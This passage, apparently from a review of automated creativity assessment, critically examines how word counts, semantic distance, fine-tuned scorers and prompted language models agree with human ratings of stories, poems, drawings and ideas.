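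Luchini and colleagues also found that their models made larger errors on the most and least original stories. They suggest this is because people disagree most about highly creative work, but the training method is probably part of the reason. If a story is equally likely to be rated 2 or 5, a model minimises its expected squared error by predicting 3.5. When a model's predictions correlate .80 with the ratings, a story rated two standard deviations above the average will typically get a prediction only about 1.3 standard deviations above the average. This matters little when comparing groups, but it means few products will pass a high cut-off.

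### Word counts and semantic distance

In *Automated Scoring of Scientific Creativity in German*, Goecke, DiStefano and colleagues trace automated scoring to the late 1960s, when Paulus used simple statistics, such as the number of words in an answer, to predict human scores on the Torrance Tests. It is still hard to do much better than word count. In the English stories above, word count alone correlated .55 with the ratings of the held-out stories and .63 with those for the held-out prompt.

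Around 2009, researchers began to use semantic distance, which measures how far an answer lies in meaning from its prompt. Software represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it in a large collection of text. The distance between two vectors u and v is:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Let "box" be (4, 3), "container" (3, 4) and "hat" (0, 5), each with a length of 5. The distance from "box" to "container" is 1 − 24/25 = .04, and the distance from "box" to "hat" is 1 − 15/25 = .40. Wearing a box as a hat therefore scores as more original than using it as a container.

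The word "photosynthesis" might be even further from "box", but it is not a use for one. Semantic distance measures only how remote an answer is, so it cannot separate a clever idea from an irrelevant one, and it misses clever ideas expressed in words close to the prompt. For long answers, the software also has to combine the distances of several words, and early versions were biased by how elaborate an answer was. *A mad method to assess idea novelty* proposes using only the word furthest from the prompt.

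Luchini and colleagues describe a comparison in which semantic distance correlated only .20 with human ratings of individual answers to the alternate uses task. A version for stories, divergent semantic integration, averages the distances between all pairs of words in the text. Luchini and colleagues cite an earlier report in which it explained 72% of the variance in human ratings. But in their own two test groups, which came from one of that report's datasets, it correlated .34 and .53 with the ratings, explaining 12% and 28% of the variance.

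*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that automatic text measures had almost no correlation with any of the 11 qualities people rated in short narratives. Open Creativity Scoring, a website that offers both semantic distance and a trained scorer, now labels semantic distance a legacy method.

### OCSAI and short answers

The trained scorer on that website is OCSAI. Peter Organisciak and colleagues created it by fine-tuning several language models on 27,217 human-rated answers to the alternate uses task, from nine studies. Scores from the best model, based on GPT-3, correlated .81 with human ratings of new answers. Training on only 6,000 answers still gave a correlation above .75. GPT-3 reached .70 without fine-tuning when its instructions included 20 rated examples.

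*Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge* misleadingly describes OCSAI's training data as expert-rated. According to *FAQ about Ocsai 1.5*, a newsletter from OCSAI's developer, the data for that version include work by Silvia and colleagues (2008), who used novice raters, and Hass and colleagues (2018), who used online workers. OCSAI's correlations therefore show that it can reproduce trained raters' scores and similar lay ratings, but not that it can reproduce the judgments of a CAT panel.

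Duplicate answers can also inflate the results. If "paperweight" appears in both the training and test data, a model can score it correctly by reproducing the rating it was trained on. The original OCSAI project removed exact duplicates, but variants such as "Paperweight" and "Weight (paper)" could remain in both sets. Version 1.5 treats all three as the same answer. When the developer used this stricter filter to test an older model on newly added English data, the model's correlation was .60. Version 1.5 reached .77, but it had trained on other answers from the same datasets.

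The newer version's performance also varies by language. On the alternate uses task, its correlation with human ratings was .75 in German, .74 in English, .54 in Chinese and .27 in Arabic. The developer is most concerned about languages written from right to left.

*Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* (2025) independently tested three systems on data collected by five research groups. Across eight studies, 2,320 people had suggested uses for 15 objects, and trained raters had scored all 49,391 answers. OCSAI's scores matched the raters' best, followed by those of GPT-4 and then CLAUS, a fine-tuned scorer whose training data included German. GPT-4 had no special training in rating creativity, so its lead over CLAUS shows that fine-tuning on a similar task does not guarantee an advantage. Translating the answers into English first gave no consistent benefit.

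An average correlation can also hide large differences between objects. When other researchers applied OCSAI to Polish answers, its correlation with human ratings ranged from .42 to .72 depending on the object.

### Metaphors, scientific ideas and longer writing

Fine-tuned models can also score metaphors. *Automatic Scoring of Metaphor Creativity with Large Language Models* (2025) used 4,589 metaphors by 1,546 people. RoBERTa's scores correlated .72 with human ratings of new metaphors and .68 on prompts absent from training. For GPT-2, an older language model, the correlations were .70 and .63. All four correlations were well above the .42 for the older method, semantic distance.

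Goecke and colleagues asked 1,272 pupils, aged about 11 to 18, why a classroom's average temperature might have risen by four degrees in 19 years. After removing duplicates, they had 13,423 answers. They trained a multilingual version of RoBERTa on 9,400 of these and tested it on 2,682, where its scores correlated .80 with human ratings.

The researchers hired 40 German speakers online as raters for $30 each, or $1,200 in total. The researchers used a planned missing design, with three or four ratings for most answers. The raters had instructions and worked examples but did not need a background in science. One answer, that a supernatural person from another dimension had made the sun hotter, got a high creativity score, though science teachers might have scored it differently.

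As the earlier section on testing showed, the highest correlation a model can reach with human ratings is the square root of the ratings' reliability. In Goecke and colleagues' study, the reliability was .74, which gives a ceiling of .86. They mention an argument that the ceiling may be .80, because agreement between human raters rarely exceeds that, but this is lower than the ceiling for their own ratings. The model came close to .86, but the study used only one prompt, so it cannot show how the model would score explanations of anything else.

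Grouchnikov, Gregory and Noh (2026), in *Using Poly-Encoders for Computationally Efficient Automated Creativity Assessment*, tried to reduce the computation needed for scoring. Their model processes the prompt and the answer separately, so it can process each prompt once and reuse the result for every answer. They trained and tested it on about 18,000 human-rated answers to 15 scientific prompts. Its scores correlated with the human ratings at .74, the same as those of an earlier scorer based on Llama 2, a language model about 16 times as large. The new model takes a hundredth of a second per answer on an ordinary computer.

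All 15 prompts appeared in both training and testing, and Grouchnikov and colleagues say the model cannot handle new prompts. They also warn that it may favour long answers and penalise dialects. Only 40% of its predictions fell within 10% of the human rating.

Luchini and colleagues also trained a model on the 1,638 stories in 11 languages mentioned earlier, all written in response to the same prompt. They split each language's stories into five parts, trained the model on four of them together with the earlier English training stories, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every part had been tested. Correlations ranged from .72 for Chinese to .87 for English and Polish. Translating everything into English gave similar results, from .73 to .86.

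In these studies, the raters whose background is known were trained raters or laypeople, not an expert panel:

| Products | Raters | Correlation on held-out products | Correlation on new prompts or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate uses (OCSAI) | Novices and laypeople in at least some studies | .81 | .60 |
| Metaphors | Human raters | .72 | .68 |
| German scientific explanations | 40 online workers | .80 | Not tested |
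| English scientific ideas | Human raters | .74 | Not tested |
| English stories | Four raters | .81 | .80 |
| Stories in 11 languages | Trained raters | .72 to .87 | .77 |

The .77 for multilingual stories comes from the random forest study below, which used a different writing task and a different panel.

None of the tests in the table used machine-written products. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found that automated scorers, including CLAUS, tended to score people's answers higher when the ideas were more unusual. For language models' answers, this link was weak, absent or reversed.

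Ordinary fine-tuning may also work less well when a task has several steps. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) tested models on such tasks against scores from a written rubric. A model fine-tuned on full responses reached a weighted kappa of .47. Fine-tuning on evidence already extracted from the responses raised this to .63. A method that extracted the evidence and then scored it, without fine-tuning, reached .64. The difficulty may therefore be finding the relevant parts of a long response.

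### How many stories must experts rate?

Training on thousands of ratings is of little use to someone who wants to avoid collecting them. In *Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories*, Baptiste Barbot and Thomas Kiekens ask how few are enough. They also object that general scorers such as OCSAI apply one fixed standard to everything, while the CAT depends on the judgments of particular experts at a particular time. They therefore tried to build a model of one panel that could score later products in its place.

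The study used 411 stories by young adults, each based on three pictures that had to illustrate its beginning, middle and end. There were four sets of pictures. Three experienced raters had scored every story using the CAT. The models' inputs were each story's word count and several measures of its divergent semantic integration, not the text itself.

The researchers compared three methods. A decision tree predicts a score through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the story has more than 150 words. A random forest builds many trees from random samples of the training stories and averages their predictions, which cancels out many of the individual trees' errors. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

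When trained on three quarters of the stories, random forests made predictions that correlated .78 with the actual panel means, compared with .67 for gradient boosting and .52 for single trees. With half the stories, the correlation fell to .74 for random forests and .38 for single trees, and stayed at .67 for gradient boosting. Random forests did better when they predicted the panel mean directly than when they predicted each rater's scores and averaged them.

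Puzzlingly, the paper lists the three raters' own scores among the predictors of their average. Predicting the average would have been almost trivial for a model that had those scores for the test stories. The correlations are too low for that, so the model presumably didn't have them.

To find the smallest useful training set, Barbot and Kiekens set aside 32 stories, half of them above the average rating and half below. They then trained random forests on between 10 and 300 of the remaining stories, using ten random selections for each size. These are some of the results:

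| Training stories | Average correlation | Lowest of ten | Highest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | .63 | .52 | .69 |
| 25 | .73 | .64 | .80 |
| 40 | .75 | .69 | .83 |
| 55 | .71 | .61 | .79 |
| 85 | .75 | .70 | .81 |
| 100 | .78 | .73 | .82 |
| 300 | .79 | .77 | .80 |

The correlation of .80 highlighted in the paper's summary was the best of ten attempts with 25 training stories. A researcher with one set of 25 rated stories should expect about .73 and could get .64. With 85 stories, every attempt reached the study's target of .70.

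All the models were also tested on the same 32 stories, so few that the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of .75 runs from about .54 to .87. The paper's narrower intervals show only how much the average varies with the choice of training stories, not with the choice of test stories.

Word count is a bigger problem. It requires no training, yet it correlated .70 with the panel's ratings across all 411 stories and .69 on the test set. A forest trained on 25 stories therefore improved on word count by only about .04.

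Barbot and Kiekens argue that the forests captured more than length, because their predictions still correlated .53 to .74 with the ratings after controlling for it. However, the study measured length in quartiles. If it also controlled for length by quartile, differences in length within each quartile could account for some of the remaining correlation.

The researchers also tested MAoSS, the multilingual story scorer from Luchini and colleagues. It had not been trained on picture stories or on this panel's ratings, but its scores correlated .77 with the ratings of all 411 stories and .80 on the test set. This is good evidence that a scorer trained on one task can work on a related one. There is therefore little reason to train a random forest for stories like these unless the panel has unusual standards.

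With story length controlled, the correlation for MAoSS was .45, lower than for any of the forests. Barbot and Kiekens conclude that the forests rely less on length. But they used all 411 stories to calculate the correlation for MAoSS and only 32 to calculate those for the forests. Also, 13 of the 15 confidence intervals for the forests include .45.

If the method works as well elsewhere, experts could make far fewer ratings. Three experts would make 255 ratings for 85 training stories instead of 1,233 for the whole collection. Even if they rated another 50 stories to test the model, they would make about two thirds fewer ratings. However, the forests' predictions were off by about half a standard deviation on average, so they are better suited to studying groups than to making decisions about individual writers.

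Story length can bias even group comparisons. If a promised prize leads people to write longer stories, a model that relies heavily on word count will probably score those stories as more creative, whether or not experts would. The researcher should compare story lengths in the two groups and have experts rate some stories from each.

### Choosing between two products

The CAT asks judges to compare products with one another, but the scorers described so far assess each one separately. A model can instead learn to choose the more creative of two products. Software then turns many such choices into scores, often with the Elo system, which chess players use for their rankings. Every product starts with the same rating, and the probability that product A will beat product B is:

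probability = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

Here A and B are the two products' current ratings. If A is 1,700 and B is 1,500, the higher-rated product should win about 76% of the time. With a typical setting that moves up to 32 points per comparison, the higher-rated product gains about 8 points if it wins, and the lower-rated product gains about 24 if it wins. The losing product loses the same number of points. After enough comparisons, products that usually win have high ratings.

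In 2026, fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 were used to give Elo ratings to answers on the Scientific Creative Thinking Test. These ratings correlated .69 with the human scores, compared with .74 for a model that predicted the scores directly. A version with 13 billion parameters did no better than one with seven billion.

One possible reason for the lower correlation is that choosing a winner discards information. A pair with human scores of 4.9 and 1.2 gets the same training label as a pair with scores of 3.1 and 3.0, even though the second result may be due to chance. Pairwise ranking also takes more computation, since 40 poems form 780 pairs. A program can compare only some of the pairs, but it still has to process most poems several times. The method may be more useful when people compare poems directly instead of rating them, which would avoid differences in how they use a rating scale.

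The models were least accurate for highly creative answers, where the human raters also disagreed most. Researchers could not use repeated runs to decide which answers people should check, because the runs did not reliably identify the predictions most likely to be wrong.

### Music and drawings

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Automated Assessment of Primary Students’ Creativity*, compared two ways of scoring music that children had made in a block-based visual programming tool to express particular emotions. Five education experts who knew the tool rated 383 programs by 194 fourth-graders, with an alpha of .81. The experts could play the music, but they received specific rating instructions, which the CAT does not allow.

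The first method combined 11 measures, such as the number of sounds, the variety of blocks and the complexity of the rhythm. Its scores correlated at .48 with the experts' average ratings. Flaws in some of the formulas may have lowered this correlation. One is meant to reward a steady beat, but it uses the variation in the time between beats, so an irregular rhythm raises the score. Another scores energetic, positive music highest on emotional expression, so a quiet, sad piece would score poorly even if it conveyed sadness well.

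In the second method, GPT-4o received two rated examples and a written description of each program's blocks and connections. Its scores correlated .68 with the experts' ratings. By the formulas in the previous section, a sixth expert's ratings should correlate about .61 with them, and the ceiling is .90. GPT-4o did slightly better than a typical additional expert, although it received no audio. But both the experts and the model may have given more elaborate programs higher ratings, so the correlation does not show that GPT-4o can judge musical quality. Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-4o, so the result is better evidence about prompting with examples than about training a scorer.

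Drawings need a model that works with images. David Cropley and Rebecca Marrone scored them with a convolutional neural network, which learns to detect small visual patterns, such as edges, and combine them into larger shapes. Barbot and Kiekens call the performance of recent systems for scoring drawings convincing, but note that most automated scoring still deals with writing.

Drawings may have a version of the length problem. A detailed picture covers more of the page than a simple sketch, so a model could learn to give higher scores to drawings with more ink. Researchers can check this by comparing how well the model's scores and a simple count of dark pixels each correlate with human ratings, and by testing the model on drawings from a different prompt.

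## Language models prompted to act as judges

A prompted judge needs no training data and can score a set of products within minutes. Test results vary widely. ChatGPT's scores for drawings had a rank correlation of .89 with a human panel's, while other models' scores were unrelated to some human ratings or were higher for the stories that trained judges rated lower. Much of this variation comes from differences in the products, the human judges and the models, so no single figure describes how well language models judge creativity.

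### ChatGPT and a panel of four

Addis and colleagues tested ChatGPT 5.2 on work that professionals in the cultural and creative industries had produced in the Strasbourg experiment. Each participant had 15 minutes to draw a picture that included three triangles, three squares and three circles, get from 27 to 6 using at least two different arithmetic operations, or write a story containing ten given words, including "cow", "planet" and "forgive". The test used only ten products of each kind because ChatGPT accepted no more than ten files in a session.

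The human ratings came from the four judges who, in 2016, were paid for each piece they rated and worked without a definition of creativity. Two were master's students, though the paper calls all four experts, and each of them judged drawings, mathematics and stories.

The researchers gave ChatGPT all ten products of one kind at once, along with the instructions the makers had followed and a short prompt to rate the creativity of each from 1 to 10. They repeated this 20 times per task, each time in a new chat with no memory of earlier ones. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published figures using the formulas given earlier.

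| | Drawings | Mathematics | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, four human judges | .90 | .72 | .63 |
| Alpha, 20 runs of ChatGPT | .996 | .977 | .999 |
| Rank correlation between ChatGPT and the panel | .89 | .54 | .55 |
| 95% confidence interval | .59 to .97 | −.13 to .87 | −.12 to .88 |
| Expected correlation for a fifth human judge | .79 | .53 | .43 |

The alphas in the second row show only that the average of ChatGPT's 20 runs is stable (see the section on testing). The correlations are more useful, and on each task they were at least as high as expected from one more judge of the same kind. But with only ten products per task, the intervals for mathematics and stories include zero, so ChatGPT could still be useless as a judge on those two tasks. For all 30 products together, the correlation was .60, with an interval from about .30 to .79.

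Without one story and one mathematical solution, the correlations for stories and mathematics would both be above .80. The judges gave the story an average of 7, while ChatGPT gave it a 4 in all 20 runs. They gave the solution an average of 2, and ChatGPT's average was 7.6. The paper concludes that ChatGPT agrees most with the panel where the judges agree most with each other. That is plausible, since an unreliable panel lowers any correlation, but the gap between .89 and .54 could also be due to chance.

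ChatGPT gave higher scores than the panel, averaging 6.6 for drawings and 6.5 for mathematics, compared with the judges' 5.7 and 4.5. Addis and colleagues report higher scores from ChatGPT in every task, but for stories the difference was only about a tenth of a point. They suggest that ChatGPT may be more open to unconventional work but acknowledge that it may simply be more generous, and their data cannot separate the two explanations.

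The paper also reports that ChatGPT's scores were less spread out than the panel's. This compares 20 runs of one model with four people, so it shows only that the runs differed less from one another than the people did. ChatGPT's average scores for the ten stories varied more than the panel's, ranging from 3 to 8 compared with 4.25 to 7.5.

The human judges rated mathematics lower than the other two tasks, but ChatGPT did not. Addis and colleagues link this difference to a known human bias in favour of art. However, ChatGPT saw one kind of product per session and may have centred its scores on the same point each time, which would also give the tasks similar averages.

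Finally, the researchers replaced each of the four human judges in turn with ChatGPT, trying two of its runs per judge on each of the three tasks. Alpha fell in 12 of the 24 substitutions. For stories, replacing one judge raised alpha from .63 to as much as .76, while replacing another lowered it to as little as .49. These results contradict the abstract, which states that substitution "does not reduce inter-rater reliability" on any of the tasks. In the body of the paper, the researchers claim only that substitution typically keeps reliability at a comparable level, and even that is hard to establish with so few products.

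### Ninety poems in three tiers

Students were poor substitutes for poets in the haiku study, so poetry is a good test of whether a model can do better than non-experts. In 2015, Carolyn Lamb and colleagues assembled a suitable set of 90 poems. They took 30 from *Poetry*, a leading magazine, 30 from magazines that paid $5 to $10 a poem, and 30 that had received no positive comments in a beginners' section of a poetry website. Non-experts recruited online then rated the poems on nine qualities.

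On most criteria, the crowd tended to rate the beginners' poems highest. Eight of the nine criteria correlated negatively with the three tiers, including quality (−.33), skill (−.35) and effort (−.45), although the correlations for imagination and value were weak enough to be due to chance. Only novelty correlated positively, at .38.

*Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o on the same poems. In the main experiment, each prompt contained 15 poems, five from each tier, in random order. The model had to score every poem from 1 to 5, use the full scale, and list the poems from best to worst. The researchers did this with 100 random sets, then ranked all 90 poems by their average position in the lists. The table shows how well the rankings matched the tiers.

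| Quality rated | Online crowd | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | −.33 | .87 | .82 |
| Novelty or innovativeness | .38 | .70 | .75 |
| Creativity | Not rated | .72 | .72 |

At a correlation of .87, if you divide Claude's ranking of the 90 poems into thirds, at most 16 poems are in the wrong third. For creativity, which CAT panels rate, up to 34 are in the wrong third.

As Sawicki and colleagues conclude, the models clearly outperformed non-expert judges at matching the tiers. But the study had no expert panel. It used place of publication instead, which is reasonable up to a point because a magazine's editors know poetry, though they also have to consider things other than creativity, such as whether a poem suits the magazine. The tiers also don't rank the 30 poems within each one.

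When Claude ranked 15 poems for creativity, with 15 points for first place and 1 for last, poems from *Poetry* averaged 11.1, those from smaller magazines 9.0 and beginners' poems 4.0. Most of its success therefore came from separating beginners' poems from published ones. The study did not test whether the models can rank beginners' poems against each other, which matters for anyone who wants to score amateur work. Haiku by college students, for example, would nearly all belong in the beginners' tier.

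The models may also have recognised some of the poems, since all 90 came from magazines or a website and could have been in the training data, perhaps with information about where they appeared. The prompt asked for a list of file names in a format that gave each poem's author and title, so the models apparently saw the poets' names. A CAT panel should never see those names, and a model could base its rating on a poet's reputation instead of the poem.

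Another result raises doubts about what the models were rating. Sawicki and colleagues asked for innovativeness, defined as being unlike other poems the model had seen, and separately for similarity to other poems. A poem that scores high on one should score low on the other. Instead, both models gave the best tier the highest scores for both qualities:

| Average points out of 15 | *Poetry* | Smaller magazines | Beginners |
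|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, innovativeness | 10.8 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| Claude, similarity | 11.2 | 8.6 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o, innovativeness | 11.0 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o, similarity | 10.4 | 8.3 | 5.3 |

The simplest explanation is that the models formed one general impression of how good each poem was and used it to answer every question. They might instead have taken "similar to other poems" to mean "like a proper poem", which would explain the similarity scores but still make them useless as a measure of conventionality. The crowd did distinguish between these qualities, rating the published poems as more novel, less typical and lower in quality.

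### Stories written by people and by models

A model can also give higher scores to work that people rate lower. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) collected short stories from 59 people and 60 language models. Each story had to use three given words in at most five sentences. Removing stories of unusual length left 431.

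Two graduate psychology students with creative writing experience rated every story from 1 to 5, without knowing which ones people had written. The paper calls them experts, though in this reference's terms they are closer to quasi-experts. Another 96 people without special training rated 273 of the stories, with five ratings for each. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 rated all 431. These are the average creativity scores:

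| Judges | Stories by people | Stories by models |
|---|---|---|
| Two graduate students | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Three language models | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The students rated the human stories 1.25 points higher than the machine-written ones, while the models rated them 1.85 points lower. If the collection were split evenly between human and machine stories, this difference alone would produce a correlation of about −.55 between the two sets of scores, even if the scores were unrelated within each half. The models agreed closely with one another, with intraclass correlations of .86 to .94, so checking only their reliability would not have revealed their disagreement with the students.

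Ismayilzada and colleagues then tried to predict each group's ratings from features of the text. The students gave higher scores to stories that differed in meaning from the others written for the same three words. The non-experts and the models gave those stories lower scores, and gave higher scores to stories that used a wider range of words. The machine-written stories were longer, more elaborate and more alike than the human ones. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the machine-written stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories.

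The paper concludes that elaborate language can look creative to an untrained reader. That may be right, but the analysis combined human and machine stories. If a judge prefers one kind, any feature that differs between the two will help predict the judge's ratings, even if the judge doesn't care about that feature.

The judges also saw different amounts of material. The students each read all 431 stories and could notice the repetition, while the average non-expert read about 14. A reader may find one story about a magical stamp original, but would not after reading 20 of them. If the models rated stories one at a time, their ratings could not reflect repetition across stories. Part of the gap could therefore come from breaking the CAT's rule that judges compare products with one another. Giving a model many of the stories together would test this.

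The students might also have recognised machine writing and marked it down. They correctly guessed whether a person or a model had written a story 94% of the time. But the non-experts, who guessed correctly 81% of the time, still preferred the machine stories, so recognising machine writing does not necessarily lead to lower scores.

Later evidence on whether models favour machine writing is mixed. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* found that models judging short narratives strongly favoured their own, and that their ratings did not correlate with the most subjective human ratings. Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, found that four models did not favour their own suggestions for using objects such as a fork or a paperclip.

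All 300 suggestions in that study came from models, so it could not test whether the judges preferred machine writing to human writing. It also had no human ratings. Al Rabeyah and colleagues instead assumed that more demanding prompts produced more creative suggestions, and the models' judgments correlated above .77 with the resulting ranking. But the judging instructions defined creativity in the same terms as the most demanding prompt, which made agreement more likely.

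If a collection includes machine-written products, or if some participants may have used a chatbot, researchers should calculate the correlation between the model's scores and the panel's separately for human and machine work. They should also calculate the gap between the average scores for human and machine work, and compare the panel's gap with the model's.

### Explaining ratings of engineering ideas

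Engineering ideas, unlike poems and stories, have to work as well as be original. *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) used solutions that undergraduates had proposed to problems such as helping people with learning impairments retain information. At least three raters with formal engineering training had already scored each solution for originality, and the study treated their combined scores as the correct ones.

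The researchers recruited 80 people with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics through an online platform and kept usable answers from 72. Each person rated the originality of 15 solutions, explained each rating in a sentence or two, and then rated how uncommon, remote from everyday ideas and clever the solution was. About half first saw three example solutions to the same problem, with scores of 1, 3 and 5. Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, did the same task with and without the examples.

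| | Correlation without examples | Correlation with examples |
|---|---|---|
| People with degrees | .44 | .47 |
| Two language models | .60 and .67 | .74 and .76 |

The models' ratings were closer to the reference scores than a typical graduate's, and examples helped the models much more than the graduates. But the human figures are for individual ratings, which are noisy. The average rating of three graduates without examples would correlate about .61 to .65 with the reference scores, which is about as well as the models did without examples. This estimate assumes that the graduates shared the original raters' standards and made independent errors, and that the reference scores had a reliability of at least .70. The study also calls the graduates experts, though a degree in biology or mathematics doesn't make someone an expert in engineering design.

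As the models' ratings became more accurate, they distinguished less between qualities. The graduates' ratings of originality, uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness correlated with one another at .45 to .67, as expected for related but different qualities. When the models were given examples, some of their ratings of the other qualities correlated as highly as .99 with their ratings of originality, so those separate scores added almost no information. This resembles the result for innovative and similar poems, though here the model gave all the ratings in one answer, which may have made them more consistent.

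People who had seen no examples also made more comparisons with other ideas in their explanations, and Laverghetta and colleagues suggest that they were searching their memories for something to compare the solution with. Without examples, people's originality ratings followed remoteness more closely. One person wrote that an idea mimics the way people encode information, and another complained that nothing in the field is really new any more. The models' explanations were more formulaic and almost always analytical. The models tended to describe an idea as a familiar concept with a novel application and then give it a moderate score. GPT-4o mini gave most solutions a 2 and almost never gave a 5.

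These explanations show how people and models justify their ratings, which may not be how they reached them. Two other models coded the explanations, and they sometimes disagreed about the patterns in the small models' answers.

### Tests of newer models

Newer models have replaced all those described so far. The newest models in the remaining tests date from spring 2026, and several of these are smaller, cheaper versions of their developers' best systems. Published studies can lag well behind the technology. *CLIN* (2026), a study of creativity in short Persian literary texts, appeared in August 2026 but tested 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

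The human judges in the newer tests are also trained raters, not established experts. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three trained evaluators rate the 1,103 ideas mentioned earlier, which were solutions to workplace problems and ways to save water. The six models' ratings correlated with the evaluators' mean at between .41 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and .52 (GPT-4.1 mini). A fourth human evaluator would be expected to reach about .57, slightly higher than any of the models.

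Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation based on having each model rate the importance of 26 standards that people use to judge creativity, from novelty to how fashionable a product is. GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast rated 20 of them as important, while the two models with the lowest correlations rated only 11 or 12 as important. The models' order by number of important standards matches their order by correlation, but the evidence comes from self-reports by six models that also differ in many other ways.

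Lyu and colleagues also had 1,195 people and the six models rate products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Adding one sentence about a product's brand, market or reputation raised people's creativity ratings by an average of .18 points and left the models' ratings almost unchanged. The researchers consider the models' insensitivity a limitation when such information is relevant and an advantage when the idea should be judged on its own. It is an advantage under the CAT, which tries to keep a maker's reputation from influencing the judges. This difference between people and models cannot explain much of the disagreement over the 1,103 ideas, because those were anonymous and had no brands.

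The newest test on pictures is Orwig and Beaty's *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026). They gave six models 992 images that participants had made by giving an image generator short sets of words, and 1,500 sketches in which people had extended an incomplete shape. Each model rated one picture at a time, with no examples. The last row of the table uses edge density instead of a model. Edge density is a simple measure of how much of a picture consists of visible edges.

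| Judge | Generated images | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | .68 | .68 |
| Gemma 4 31B | .66 | .55 |
| Kimi K2.5 | .64 | .60 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | .64 | .57 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | .61 | .29 |
| GLM-5v Turbo | .57 | .49 |
| Edge density | .17 | .64 |

On the generated images, the models clearly responded to more than visual detail, but the paper does not report enough to tell whether they matched a human rater. The three people who rated the images had an intraclass correlation of .66, which could describe either their average or a single rater. If it describes their average, a fourth rater should correlate about .51 with the other three, and every model did better. If it describes a single rater, the fourth should correlate about .75, and every model did worse.

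The results for sketches are less encouraging. Edge density alone correlated more strongly with the human ratings than five of the six models did. When edge density was controlled for, Gemini 3 Flash still had a correlation of .56, so its ratings reflected something else that people value. GPT-5.4 Mini's correlation fell to .17.

Orwig and Beaty also checked whether three of the models correctly identified what the sketches showed. The models' reasoning named the right object, or nearly the right one, about 65% of the time. Yet their ratings agreed with people's almost as well when they had misidentified the object (.43) as when they had identified it (.49). Agreement was highest, at .55, for 82 sketches that people could not identify. A model that misidentifies the object can hardly be rating the originality of the idea, so these models were probably responding mainly to general properties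 of the drawing, such as detail and composition. The human raters may have been doing so as well.

All six models scored the generated images higher than people did and the sketches lower. People gave the sketches an average of 2.95 out of 5, while the models' averages ranged from 1.79 to 2.19, even though they were prompted to ignore artistic quality. Correcting the models' scores based on one kind of picture would therefore move them further from people's scores on the other.

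### Which prompting choices change the result

Several of these studies changed one part of the procedure and measured the effect. The table lists correlations with each study's own reference scores, so the rows cannot be compared with each other.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 15 poems per prompt instead of 90, Claude 3 Opus rating quality | .57 | .87 |
| The same change, rating creativity | .63 | .72 |
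| List position instead of a 1-to-5 score, Claude 3 Opus rating creativity | .68 | .72 |
| The same change, GPT-4o | .77 | .72 |
| Three rated examples, two small models rating engineering ideas | .60 and .67 | .74 and .76 |
| Reasoning switched on, Kimi K2.5 rating generated images | .64 | .65 |
| The same change, Qwen 3.6 Plus | .64 | .56 |

Sawicki and colleagues got a complete ranking of 90 poems from GPT-4o in only three of 20 attempts, while both models they tested ranked sets of 15 every time. The smaller sets also gave higher correlations, but some of that gain may come from balanced sets and additional averaging. Each set of 15 had exactly five poems from each tier, and each poem appeared in about 17 sets on average, compared with ten rankings of the full 90.

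Rating poems one at a time worked less well than ranking them in batches. When GPT-4o sorted individual poems into the three tiers, with a description of each tier, its correlation was .62. An older version of GPT-4 reached only .34 and put no poems in the lowest tier. Ranking poems against each other prevents this leniency and follows the CAT more closely, so batches of about 15 are a sensible starting point for short poems.

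A model judge should answer the same question as the human judges. Claude's ranking of the same 15-poem sets matched the tiers much better for quality than for creativity, probably because the tiers reflect quality more than creativity. A panel that rated creativity might agree more with Claude's creativity ranking, so this result does not mean that researchers should ask about quality.

Asking for additional scores can also change the main one. In a second study, Addis and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the same 30 products for overall creativity together with fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Averaged over 20 runs, the overall scores had a rank correlation of .79 with those from the simpler prompt. The researchers consider this reassuringly high, but averages of 20 runs are very stable, so most of the change in the ranking must come from the new prompt. Single runs are less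 dependable: with either prompt, the most and least representative runs correlated only .68. Averaging 20 runs of one prompt reduces that noise but cannot show the effect of the wording, so researchers should also try several reasonable prompts, with several runs of each.

Rated examples produced the most consistent gains. Besides the engineering result, Orwig and Beaty cite an earlier test on the alternate uses task in which examples raised GPT-4's correlation with human ratings from .53 to .66. The examples should cover the whole scale and come from the same panel or a very similar one, because the model learns that panel's standards from them. They must also be kept out of the test set. Adding examples is the first improvement worth trying because it takes only a few ratings, but a researcher who needs separate scores for several qualities should check that the examples have not made those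 scores identical.

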